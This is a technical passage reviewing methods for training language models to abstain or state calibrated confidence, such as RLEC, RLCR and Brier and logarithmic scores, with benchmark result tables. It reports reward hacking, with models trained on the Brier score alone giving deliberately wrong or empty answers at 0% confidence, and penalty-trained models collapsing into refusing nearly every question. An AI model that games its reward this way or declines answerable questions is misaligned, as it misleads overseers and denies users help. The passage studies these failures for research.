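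The penalty for a wrong answer is 81 times as large at a threshold of 0.9 as at 0.1 when b = 0, but only nine times as large when b = 1. With b = 1, a right answer also scores 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold. A group that contains only right and wrong answers therefore produces the same update whatever the threshold, so the model can learn to treat thresholds differently only from groups that include abstentions.

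RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The large differences at the start help the model learn to distinguish thresholds, and the smaller rewards later keep the updates stable.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Base on 30,000 questions, half math problems and half from HotpotQA with some of the supporting documents removed. They set the threshold to 0 for a tenth of the examples and picked it at random from 0 to 0.9 for the rest. They call the threshold a confidence target because accuracy on answered questions should be at least that high.

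### How closely accuracy matches the target

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Under the same conditions, models trained with a binary reward, a fixed penalty of 1 or Wu and colleagues' method hardly changed their behaviour.

RLEC made the model respond to the target, but 81% accuracy is well short of 90%. A target of 0.9 implies a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. At that penalty, a model that gets 81% of its answers right loses an average of 0.9 points per answer, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

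There are also large differences between benchmarks that don't show in the averages. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, counting the shortfall as zero where accuracy is above the target. The larger model is Qwen3 30B.

| Benchmark | 4B: right when it must answer | 4B: average shortfall | 30B: average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 0 | 0 |
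| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 70.5% | 0 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (facts, with documents) | 67.6% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 67.4% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 36.2% | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | 19.8% | 9.0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 14.2% | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 4.8% | 38.1 | 36.8 |

The model met most targets on mathematics and on questions similar to its training data. The 9-point figure for AIME may exaggerate the problem. Because He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, a model that met every lower target and declined every question at the 0.9 target would get exactly this figure.

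On SimpleQA Verified, the 4B model's shortfall was 38.1 points, almost the same as the 38.9 points for the model trained with a binary reward. The 4B model gave fewer wrong answers, which roughly halved the points it lost, but its remaining answers were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model few answerable questions to separate from the rest. That explains low coverage, but a model that followed the target would also decline the questions it could not answer.

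The model handled new accuracy targets better than new subjects. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95, sampling 1,024 responses per problem at each target. The abstention rate rose fairly smoothly with the target, and accuracy on answered questions generally met it, including for targets between 0.90 and 0.95, which were outside the training range.

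Moon had less success with supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 7B on examples that answered or abstained according to two stated thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3. It should have answered more at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and scored above zero at two thresholds it hadn't seen. This suggests that a model needs examples at many thresholds, although the second version also had 50% more training examples and came from a single run.

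Both versions depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the first version answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 90%. With the same line added, the second version answered 93%. He and colleagues tested RLEC with the prompt they had used in training, so it isn't clear whether their model would still follow a target that was worded differently. They also report rates for whole benchmarks, which don't show whether the model ever declines a question at one target and answers it at a higher one.

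### The effect of the schedule

The evidence for removing the division is stronger than the evidence for changing b during training. When He and colleagues fixed b at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b at 0.5, it distinguished them only after about 400 training steps, and with b at 1, it hardly distinguished them at all.

Averaged equally over the eight benchmarks, the final shortfall was larger with the schedule (11.4 points) than with b = 0 (9.6) or b = 0.5 (9.4). He and colleagues still chose the schedule because it preserved slightly more accuracy when the model had to answer. With one training run per setting, such small differences could be due to chance.

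The run with b = 1 had a shortfall of 10.9 points, slightly lower than with the schedule, even though that model barely responded to the target. A generally cautious model can have a low shortfall without adjusting to the target, so an evaluator has to compare behaviour across thresholds, as in Moon's experiment.

### One model or one for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* argues that each penalty needs its own model. In its logic-puzzle experiment, the best model at a given scoring penalty was usually one trained with a similar penalty. The paper attributes this to the models' limited number of parameters, which it argues restricts each model to one balance between errors and abstentions.

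The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because its prompts told the models to abstain if they weren't sufficiently confident but didn't state the penalty. A model that isn't given the penalty has to behave the same way at every penalty, however many parameters it has, so its behaviour can suit only some of them.

A model should be able to follow any stated threshold by comparing it with one estimate of its chance of being right, without separate knowledge for each penalty. Limited capacity may make that estimate less accurate, but this would also affect a model trained for a single penalty.

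According to Moon, the same project also trained a single model that was told the penalty, but it responded only weakly. By contrast, RLEC's single model changed its behaviour with the target and lost little of its ability to answer. When the 4B model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after training with a binary reward. For the 30B model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

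These results show that one model can adapt to different penalties, but not whether a model specialised for each penalty would do better. He and colleagues compared RLEC with only one fixed-penalty model, which was trained with a penalty of 1 and kept the division that RLEC removes. A fairer comparison would be to train one model with stated thresholds and several others with a single penalty each, using the same questions and no division, and then score them all at every penalty.

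Until someone makes that comparison, the choice depends mainly on how the model will be used. If errors always do about the same harm, a model trained separately for one penalty doesn't have to interpret a threshold in the prompt, so changes in the prompt's wording can't alter the threshold. If the harm varies between requests, a single model that reads the threshold from the prompt avoids a separate training run for each penalty, but its developer needs to check that it meets the targets on the kinds of question users will ask.

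## Training that rewards accurate confidence

A developer can leave abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, as in "Canberra, 70%", and the reward depends on both. Once the model is in use, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, which can vary by request.

### Proper scoring rules

Training that rewards accurate confidence works only if the model gets the highest expected reward when its stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being correct, q. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if every other value of c gives a lower expected reward.

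The most obvious score isn't proper. It deducts the gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with q = 0.7 that states 70% loses 0.3 points when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, or 0.42 on average. If it states 100%, it loses only 0.3 on average, so it does better by exaggerating.

The Brier score squares the gap, which makes large gaps count for more. Its expected value is

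q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals q. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even if the model reports its chances exactly. The table gives both losses for q = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Average gap | Average squared gap (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | **0.21** |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | **0.30** | 0.30 |

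The grader can use this score without knowing q, because it checks only whether each answer is right. If the model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right, stating 70% confidence on those questions gives it the lowest average loss.

### A penalty at every threshold

The Brier score also follows from the hallucination penalty. Take the version that gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and a rule gives its answer only when c is above t. Now average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Thresholds above c add nothing, because the rule withholds the answer there, so the average is

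- for a right answer, ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2;
- for a wrong answer, ∫₀ᶜ (−t) dt = −c²/2.

Another possible reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c², which are exactly twice the averages above. With c = 0.8, the averaged penalty gives 0.48 for a right answer and −0.32 for a wrong one, while correctness minus the Brier score gives 0.96 and −0.64.

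Training on correctness minus the Brier score is therefore penalty training at every threshold at once, so the developer doesn't have to choose λ or state it in the prompt. Wu and colleagues derived their reward by averaging over thresholds after training with random thresholds in the prompt failed. Averaging removes one source of noise because it scores every reply at all thresholds instead of one picked at random.

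The thresholds need not have equal weight. Wu and colleagues show that the averaged reward is strictly proper as long as every threshold has some weight. If a developer averaged only over thresholds above 0.8, a model would earn the same reward for stating 10% as for stating 75%, so the reward would not train it to distinguish them. Che and colleagues tried a Brier score that was flat below the threshold they cared about. The learned confidence moved to the threshold, and decisions to answer or abstain were never better than with the full score.

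### Why the reward needs a correctness term

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. For example, it could name Atlantis as the capital of every country and have a loss of zero. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% has an average loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

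If a model accurately reports its probability q of being correct, its expected reward under the Brier score alone is −q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. Below that point, the model can raise its expected reward by answering less accurately and honestly reporting the lower probability. At q = 0.3, for example, the slope 2q − 1 is −0.4, so each percentage point of accuracy the model gives up raises its expected reward by about 0.004.

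In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier score alone. The model came to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy 0%.

The remedy is to add α points for a right answer. The expected reward of an honest report becomes αq − q(1 − q).

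| Chance of being right | Brier alone (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

With α = 1, the expected reward is q², so an answer that is more likely to be right always scores higher. A smaller weight isn't enough. With α = 0.5, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of being right scores −0.04, which is worse than a deliberate error.

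Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) and use α = 1. They prove that, whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when it states that answer's true chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers with accurate confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, provided α is at least as large as the loss on a right answer minus the loss on a wrong one at every confidence level q. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so α = 1 is just large enough.

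Che and colleagues argue for a weight α above 1. They calculate that, at a given confidence c, the reward rises with accuracy at a rate of α − 1 + 2c. When α is 1 and c is 0, this rate is zero. A right answer given with 0% confidence then earns 1 − 1 = 0 points, the same as a wrong one, so a model that reports 0% confidence has no incentive to become more accurate. With α = 2, the right answer would earn 1 point.

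This is consistent with the theorem, which is about which reply has the highest expected reward. Che and colleagues address how strongly training pushes the model toward that reply. If q and c are both 0.02, the rate is 0.04 with α = 1 and 1.04 with α = 2, so the choice of α matters most for questions the model almost never gets right. A larger α doesn't change the best value of c, but it makes accurate confidence a smaller part of the total reward.

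The case for a larger weight is mainly theoretical so far. RLCR kept its accuracy with a weight of 1 in the experiments described below. Che and colleagues trained with a weight of 2, but they used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they didn't test confidence stated in words.

Confidence training also avoids two problems of penalty training. The model always answers, so it can't drift into refusing everything. And it can learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, which has no effect under a fixed penalty. Under RLCR, a wrong answer scores −0.04 with 20% confidence and −0.81 with 90%, so the update favours answers given with lower confidence.

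### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule, with a loss of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It penalizes extreme confidence that proves wrong much more severely than the Brier score does.

| Stated confidence in a wrong answer | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
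| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

The Brier loss can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so no correctness weight α is always large enough to make an honest attempt better than a deliberate error. For the logarithmic score, the loss on a right answer minus the loss on a wrong one is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. With α = 1, an honest attempt at q = 0.3 has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0. The honest attempt is better only when q is above about 0.65.

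Damani and colleagues compared the Brier and logarithmic scores in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the model made real predictions and got 34.4% right, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

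On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score caused no such collapse. The model trained with it got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The game's prompt also made the deliberate error unusually easy to find, because it included an invalid answer and instructions for using it.

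A developer can also keep the logarithmic score and prevent deliberate errors by training only the model's confidence ratings, as Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did in *Rewarding Doubt*. Their model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered questions from TriviaQA and was trained to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. To keep the loss finite, they limited how close to 0 or 1 the confidence could be when they calculated the reward. Before training, the model got 63% of the questions right, and its confidence was off by an average of 35 percentage points. They report much better calibration after training, including on tasks that were not part of it. Because the answers are fixed, the method can't lower or raise accuracy.

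Wu and colleagues instead derive a logarithmic reward from the penalty. They weight each threshold t in the average in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts most of the weight near 0 and 1 and produces a logarithmic score plus a bonus for right answers. They limit both the thresholds and the confidence to the range from ε to 1 − ε, where ε is small. Before rescaling, the bonus is then ln((1 − ε)/ε) (about 4.6 for ε = 0.01) and equals the largest possible difference in losses. The reward therefore meets the condition in the RLCR theorem without separate tuning of the correctness weight.

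Models may be able to game other designs. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends RLCR to correctness bonuses that vary with stated confidence, and reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

### RLCR compared with the binary reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Base using GRPO without a KL term or division by the standard deviation. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

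One version trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one of them, and a third with neither, so the model often had too little information. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a binary reward and asked for its confidence after each answer. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether those answers were right.

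In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence. Separation is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns are averages over six unfamiliar test sets for the HotpotQA version and five for the mathematics version.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: calibration error |
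|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
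| Binary reward, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR's accuracy was less than one point below the binary reward's on both kinds of training question. The margin of error on HotpotQA is about three points either way, so the difference there could be due to chance.

The binary-reward model's stated confidence on HotpotQA was almost useless. It answered 63% of questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had by claiming 100% confidence every time. The RLCR model's confidence varied much more and closely matched its accuracy.

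A model can have a low calibration error without being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If it gave 62% confidence for every answer and got 62% right, its calibration error would be zero but its separation only 0.5. RLCR's separation of 0.69 is clearly better than that, but far from perfect. On mathematics, the classifier separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did, but using the classifier requires training and running a second model.

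Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the request to analyse the answer. The same request lowered the binary model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, RLCR's model still had an error of only 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

The results also depend on the starting model. After training on HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had a calibration error of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the binary reward. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, a much smaller difference. For both models, accuracy differed by less than a point between the two rewards.

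### Results on unfamiliar questions

The averages for unfamiliar questions hide large differences between test sets. The table shows the models trained on HotpotQA.

| Test set | Binary: accuracy | RLCR: accuracy | Binary: calibration error | RLCR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
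| GPQA (difficult science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR's higher average accuracy comes almost entirely from the two mathematics sets. The original model answered 46.8% of MATH-500 problems correctly, so RLCR preserved most of an ability that training with the binary reward weakened.

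On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model was worse calibrated than the model trained with the binary reward. Damani and colleagues point out that the binary model states 85% to 100% confidence on everything, which happens to be close to its accuracy of about 90% on this test. The RLCR model got only 8.7% of its answers wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.087 of its calibration error of 0.30. It must have been mostly underconfident.

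On SimpleQA, the same model was mostly overconfident. One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (the correct answer is Annick Bricaud). The binary model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. RLCR's model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, adding that this was not a well-known figure in the field. This answer is also wrong, but a rule that withholds answers below 50% confidence would withhold it.

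Some inconsistencies in a model's confidence are visible without knowing the right answer. If a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in the different answers it gives across several attempts should total no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, though much closer to 100% than the binary model's.

Before the main training, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the mathematics model on 500 examples to improve its written analyses. This reduced its calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.25 to 0.18, but also lowered its accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

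### Confidence training on mathematics problems

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared three sources of confidence:

- **Brier:** the model states its confidence, and the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, as in RLCR.
- **Logarithmic:** the model states its confidence, and the reward gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.
- **Critic:** the model trains with a binary reward, and its confidence comes from the critic. This is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods use to predict the reward. Training minimises the critic's squared error, so with a binary reward its prediction is an estimate of the chance of being right.

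Each cell below gives accuracy, calibration error and separation. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the one used for RLCR. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very difficult problems. GPT-5 stated its confidence without any of this training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% / 0.33 / 0.79 | 29.1% / 0.63 / 0.72 | 6.2% / 0.82 / 0.56 |
| Binary reward | 70.5% / 0.22 / 0.88 | 36.1% / 0.56 / 0.79 | – |
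| Brier | 75.5% / 0.03 / 0.96 | 39.5% / 0.18 / 0.90 | 5.8% / 0.46 / 0.70 |
| Logarithmic | 70.1% / 0.08 / 0.89 | 36.4% / 0.17 / 0.85 | – |
| Critic | 70.2% / 0.07 / 0.91 | 38.7% / 0.06 / 0.88 | 3.1% / 0.67 / 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | – | 68.0% / 0.16 / 0.71 | 43.8% / 0.10 / 0.84 |

On mathematics, all three methods greatly improved calibration, with accuracy about the same as or higher than with the binary reward. The small model separated its right and wrong answers on BeyondAIME better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 solved far more problems.

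Wu and colleagues also calculated how much withholding low-confidence answers improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no improvement, the gain on BeyondAIME was 0.80 for the Brier version, 1.10 for the logarithmic version and 1.20 for the critic, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. The logarithmic version had the largest gains on AIME 2024 and 2025, but the Brier version separated right from wrong answers better on all three sets.

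The results on SimpleQA are less impressive than the paper's summary suggests. Wu and colleagues describe the small model's calibration error on these questions as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 0.46, close to Gemini's 0.45 but well above Grok's 0.31. The model got only 5.8% right, so it could have had an error near zero by stating about 6% confidence every time. Training on mathematics made it less overconfident about facts, but it was still very overconfident. The improvement in separation from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence that the skill transferred.

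They also trained versions that rate each step of a solution, although the reward depends only on the final answer. Multiplying the ratings gives a confidence for the whole solution, but this lets the model overrate every step. Ten steps rated 80% give a product of only 11%, which may be about right for the solution even though 80% is too high for a faulty step. If the lowest rating is used instead, the model has to rate at least one step low to give the whole solution a low confidence. On BeyondAIME, separation between right and wrong steps, as judged by GPT-5, was 0.79 with the lowest rating, 0.74 with the product and 0.62 before training.

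Accurate confidence can help in choosing between several answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence will help. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that produces one right and one wrong answer to a question and states 50% for both. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to prefer the right answer.

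### What stated confidence measures

Without special training, a model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

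Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted correctness. When the models picked one of ten confidence levels, separation was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the later choice across the eight combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.13. Kumaran also calculated confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options. This measure had a median difference of only 0.02 and predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with a separation of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

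A less worrying explanation for the difference is that the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below some cutoff. Stated confidence would then predict abstention very well, even if it were based only on evidence about correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted whether the model would abstain, but was close to chance at predicting whether it was right. In four models that reason before answering, stated confidence also tracked whether the model committed to an answer more closely than whether the answer was correct.

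Kumaran does not describe any of these models as trained with a confidence reward. Training with a proper score should tie stated confidence more closely to correctness, because the score depends on whether the answer is right rather than on whether the model would stand by it. Separation on HotpotQA rose from 0.54 to 0.69 under RLCR, which is consistent with this.

But a model can also reduce its calibration error by lowering all its confidence scores until their average matches its accuracy, while still giving the highest scores to the answers it is most ready to stand by. This may be partly what happens on unfamiliar questions, since RLCR's separation was only 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on GPQA. Repeating Kumaran's test on the same model before and after confidence training would show how much the training changes what the scores measure.

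## Penalty training and confidence training compared

A developer who wants fewer false answers can train a model to abstain, or train it to report its confidence accurately and then filter out its low-confidence answers. Three preprints from August and October 2026 compare these two approaches, or close variants of them. Their results differ, partly because each experiment suits one approach better than the other.

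### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should use the same starting model, training questions, computing budget and grader for both approaches. Even then, two models that answer different shares of the questions are hard to rank. If model A answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 48 right, while model B answers 30 and gets 27 right, A gives more correct answers, but B is right more often when it answers.

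| | Coverage | Right among answered | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 36 | 12 | −60 |
| Model B | 30% | 90% | 24 | 18 | 0 |

Model B's answers are more reliable, but A scores higher whenever the penalty is below about 2.3. An evaluator can decide between them by choosing a penalty that fits the intended use, or by comparing both models at equal coverage. For equal coverage, A would have to drop its 30 least certain answers, which requires some measure of confidence to rank them. If 29 of the remaining 30 were right, A would be the better model at B's coverage.

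If a model reports its confidence, an evaluator can test it at many thresholds. Picking the best threshold after seeing the test results unfairly favours confidence training. The evaluator should derive the threshold from the penalty or choose it using a separate set of questions.

### Two rewards on one mix of questions

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both methods on the mix of hard and easy questions that had led the penalty-trained model to refuse almost everything. They trained each version three times, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The confidence version answered every question during training, earning 2 points for a right answer and losing points according to the Brier score. After training, a rule withheld any answer whose confidence was below the threshold set by the penalty.

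In the confidence version, coverage of easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% during training. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22.

When forced to answer, the model was right on more than 90% of the easy questions, so the accuracy figure may count withheld answers as incorrect. If so, part of the gain in accuracy comes from answers that the rule newly let through, not from better knowledge. The coverage figure is also for easy questions only, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers to hard questions would have passed the same threshold.

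Coverage of about 80% is still too low for questions that the model nearly always gets right. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they measured the model's confidence. They used a linear probe on its internal state rather than confidence the model stated in words.

The 7B model was trained once with each method. The confidence-trained version ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. The penalty-trained version had an average probability of only 65% of answering an easy question, even after its late recovery.

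Che and colleagues also simulated both approaches with λ = 4.5, varying how well the model's internal signal separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The table shows coverage, then the score in points per hundred questions.

| Quality of the signal | Best possible | Penalty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% / 0.5 | 0% / 0 | 3.4% / 0.5 |
| Medium | 25.9% / 7.4 | 0% / 0 | 24.6% / 7.4 |
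| Strong | 46.9% / 19.9 | 0% / 0 | 44.2% / 19.4 |

The simulated penalty version did much better when the researchers replaced the usual KL term, which weakens as the model stops answering, with a term that pulls the model's parameters directly toward their starting values. Coverage reached 23.4% with the medium signal and 46.8% with the strong one, although the model still answered nothing with the weak signal. Much of the confidence version's advantage therefore depends on a weakness of the KL term. According to Che and colleagues, developers of commercial systems do not normally use the replacement.

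This is the best matched of the three comparisons, although the researchers built the mix so that answering everything would lose points. It is good evidence that confidence training avoids a failure that penalty training is prone to, but it can't be used to judge which approach is better when penalty training works.

### RLEC and RLCR at two model sizes

He and colleagues compared two methods that both produced working models. RLEC, their own method, puts the penalty in the prompt and trains the model to follow it. RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, rewards correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B with each method under the same settings, then tested them on eight benchmarks at ten targets from 0 to 0.9. For RLCR, an external rule withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the target.

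The common score gives 1 − t points for a right answer and deducts t points for a wrong one, averaged over the ten targets. It suits both methods because both rewards are based on it.

In the table, the shortfall is the average number of percentage points by which accuracy on answered questions missed the target. All figures pool the questions from the eight benchmarks.

| Model and training | Right when it must answer | Average shortfall | Score per 100 questions |
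|---|---|---|---|
| **4B** | | | |
| Binary reward | 58.2% | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 23.5 |
| RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| **30B** | | | |
| Binary reward | 64.0% | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 23.6 |
| RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 | 26.1 |

Neither method reduced the models' general ability much. On the common score, RLCR did better at 4B and RLEC did better at 30B. The ranking is the same when all benchmarks are weighted equally.

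The 4B model's shortfall of 9.0 under RLCR probably comes from a lack of answers at the 0.9 target, although He and colleagues read the 4B shortfalls as a sign that RLEC complies better with the target. They count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every lower target but answered nothing at 0.9 would have a shortfall of exactly 9.0. RLCR has that shortfall on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and MMLU-Pro as well as in the pooled figures. The 4B model evidently almost never stated a confidence of 90% or more, so it was too cautious at the highest target. If a target with no answers counted as met, RLCR's pooled shortfall would be close to zero, lower than RLEC's.

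At 30B, RLEC's higher score comes from factual questions. It scored −1.5 on AA-Omniscience, compared with −17.3 for RLCR, and −13.2 on SimpleQA Verified, compared with −31.1. RLCR was slightly ahead on MATH-500, AIME and both science benchmarks. At 4B, however, RLCR did better on both factual sets.

RLCR's results on SimpleQA Verified are also hard to explain by size alone. The 4B RLCR model lost less than half as many points as the 4B binary model, while the 30B RLCR model lost slightly more than its binary counterpart. He and colleagues trained each model only once, so a second run could give different results. Both methods scored below zero on this benchmark at both sizes, and would have done better by declining every question.

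The difference between the 30B models almost disappeared when they were compared at equal coverage. RLEC made slightly fewer errors in the pooled results, and RLCR made slightly fewer when the benchmarks counted equally. The two models seem to have been about equally good at separating their better answers from their worse ones, so RLEC's higher score probably comes from a better-placed cutoff. A developer using RLCR could try to correct this by using a separate set of questions to adjust the model's confidence.

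That correction is limited because the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so no threshold can separate two answers that both have a confidence of 0.8. RLEC allows finer control, and at 30B it could reach lower coverage than RLCR, which is useful when errors have serious consequences.

### A separate component that selects answers

A developer can also leave the answering model alone and train something else to judge its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes an experiment that compares this with penalty training on Qwen3-14B, using short factual questions. There were three arrangements:

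- In penalty training, the model learned to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, which the prompt stated. The researchers tried four variants.
- In the filter, the original model answered and then judged whether its answer was true. A formula with two constants, fitted on 500 questions, turned this judgement into a probability of being correct.
- In the selector, a separately trained set of parameters made the judgement. It had learned from 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, and the researchers then adjusted it in the same way as the filter.

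They tested every method at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. Penalty training had not used either value. The table averages the two thresholds and, for trained methods, three runs. For each set of questions, it shows coverage, the share of answers that were wrong, and the score per hundred questions. At threshold t, the score again gives 1 − t points for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one.

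| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% / 42.9% / −14.1 | 57.1% / 74.1% / −27.9 |
| Penalty, two groups of four replies, one threshold per question | 27.5% / 28.7% / −0.9 | 12.8% / 55.6% / −3.8 |
| Penalty, one group of eight, one threshold per question | 31.0% / 25.7% / −0.1 | 12.5% / 54.1% / −3.6 |
| Penalty, one group of eight, all three thresholds | 27.6% / 22.1% / 0.9 | 10.0% / 48.5% / −2.3 |
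| As above, but with the reward fixed at t = 0.75 | 46.3% / 31.0% / −2.7 | 23.4% / 58.5% / −7.7 |
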